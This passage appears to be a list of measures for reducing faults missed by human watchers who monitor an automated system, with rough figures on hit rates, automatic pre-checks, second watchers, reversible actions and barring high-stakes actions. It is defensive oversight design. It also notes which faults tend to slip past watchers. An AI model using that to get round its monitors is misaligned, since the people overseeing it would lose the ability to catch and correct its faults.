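- Improve the machine. At a 70 percent hit rate, it could make no more than one fault in 3,600 actions, and probably fewer, since people miss a larger share of rarer faults.
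- Add an automatic check before the watcher. A check that stopped three quarters of the faults would leave 150 a year, of which a watcher at 70 percent would miss 45. The total would be higher if the check let through mostly the faults that people also find hard to see.
- Make faults easier to recognise, or give each watcher fewer actions an hour.
- Ask watchers to report more doubtful actions, and pay for the staff to investigate them.
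- Add a second watcher who cannot see the first one's decisions, and give each of them individual feedback.
- Delay the machine's actions or make them reversible, so that a missed fault does less harm and the employer can tolerate more of them.
- Stop the machine from taking actions in which even one missed fault would be unacceptable.
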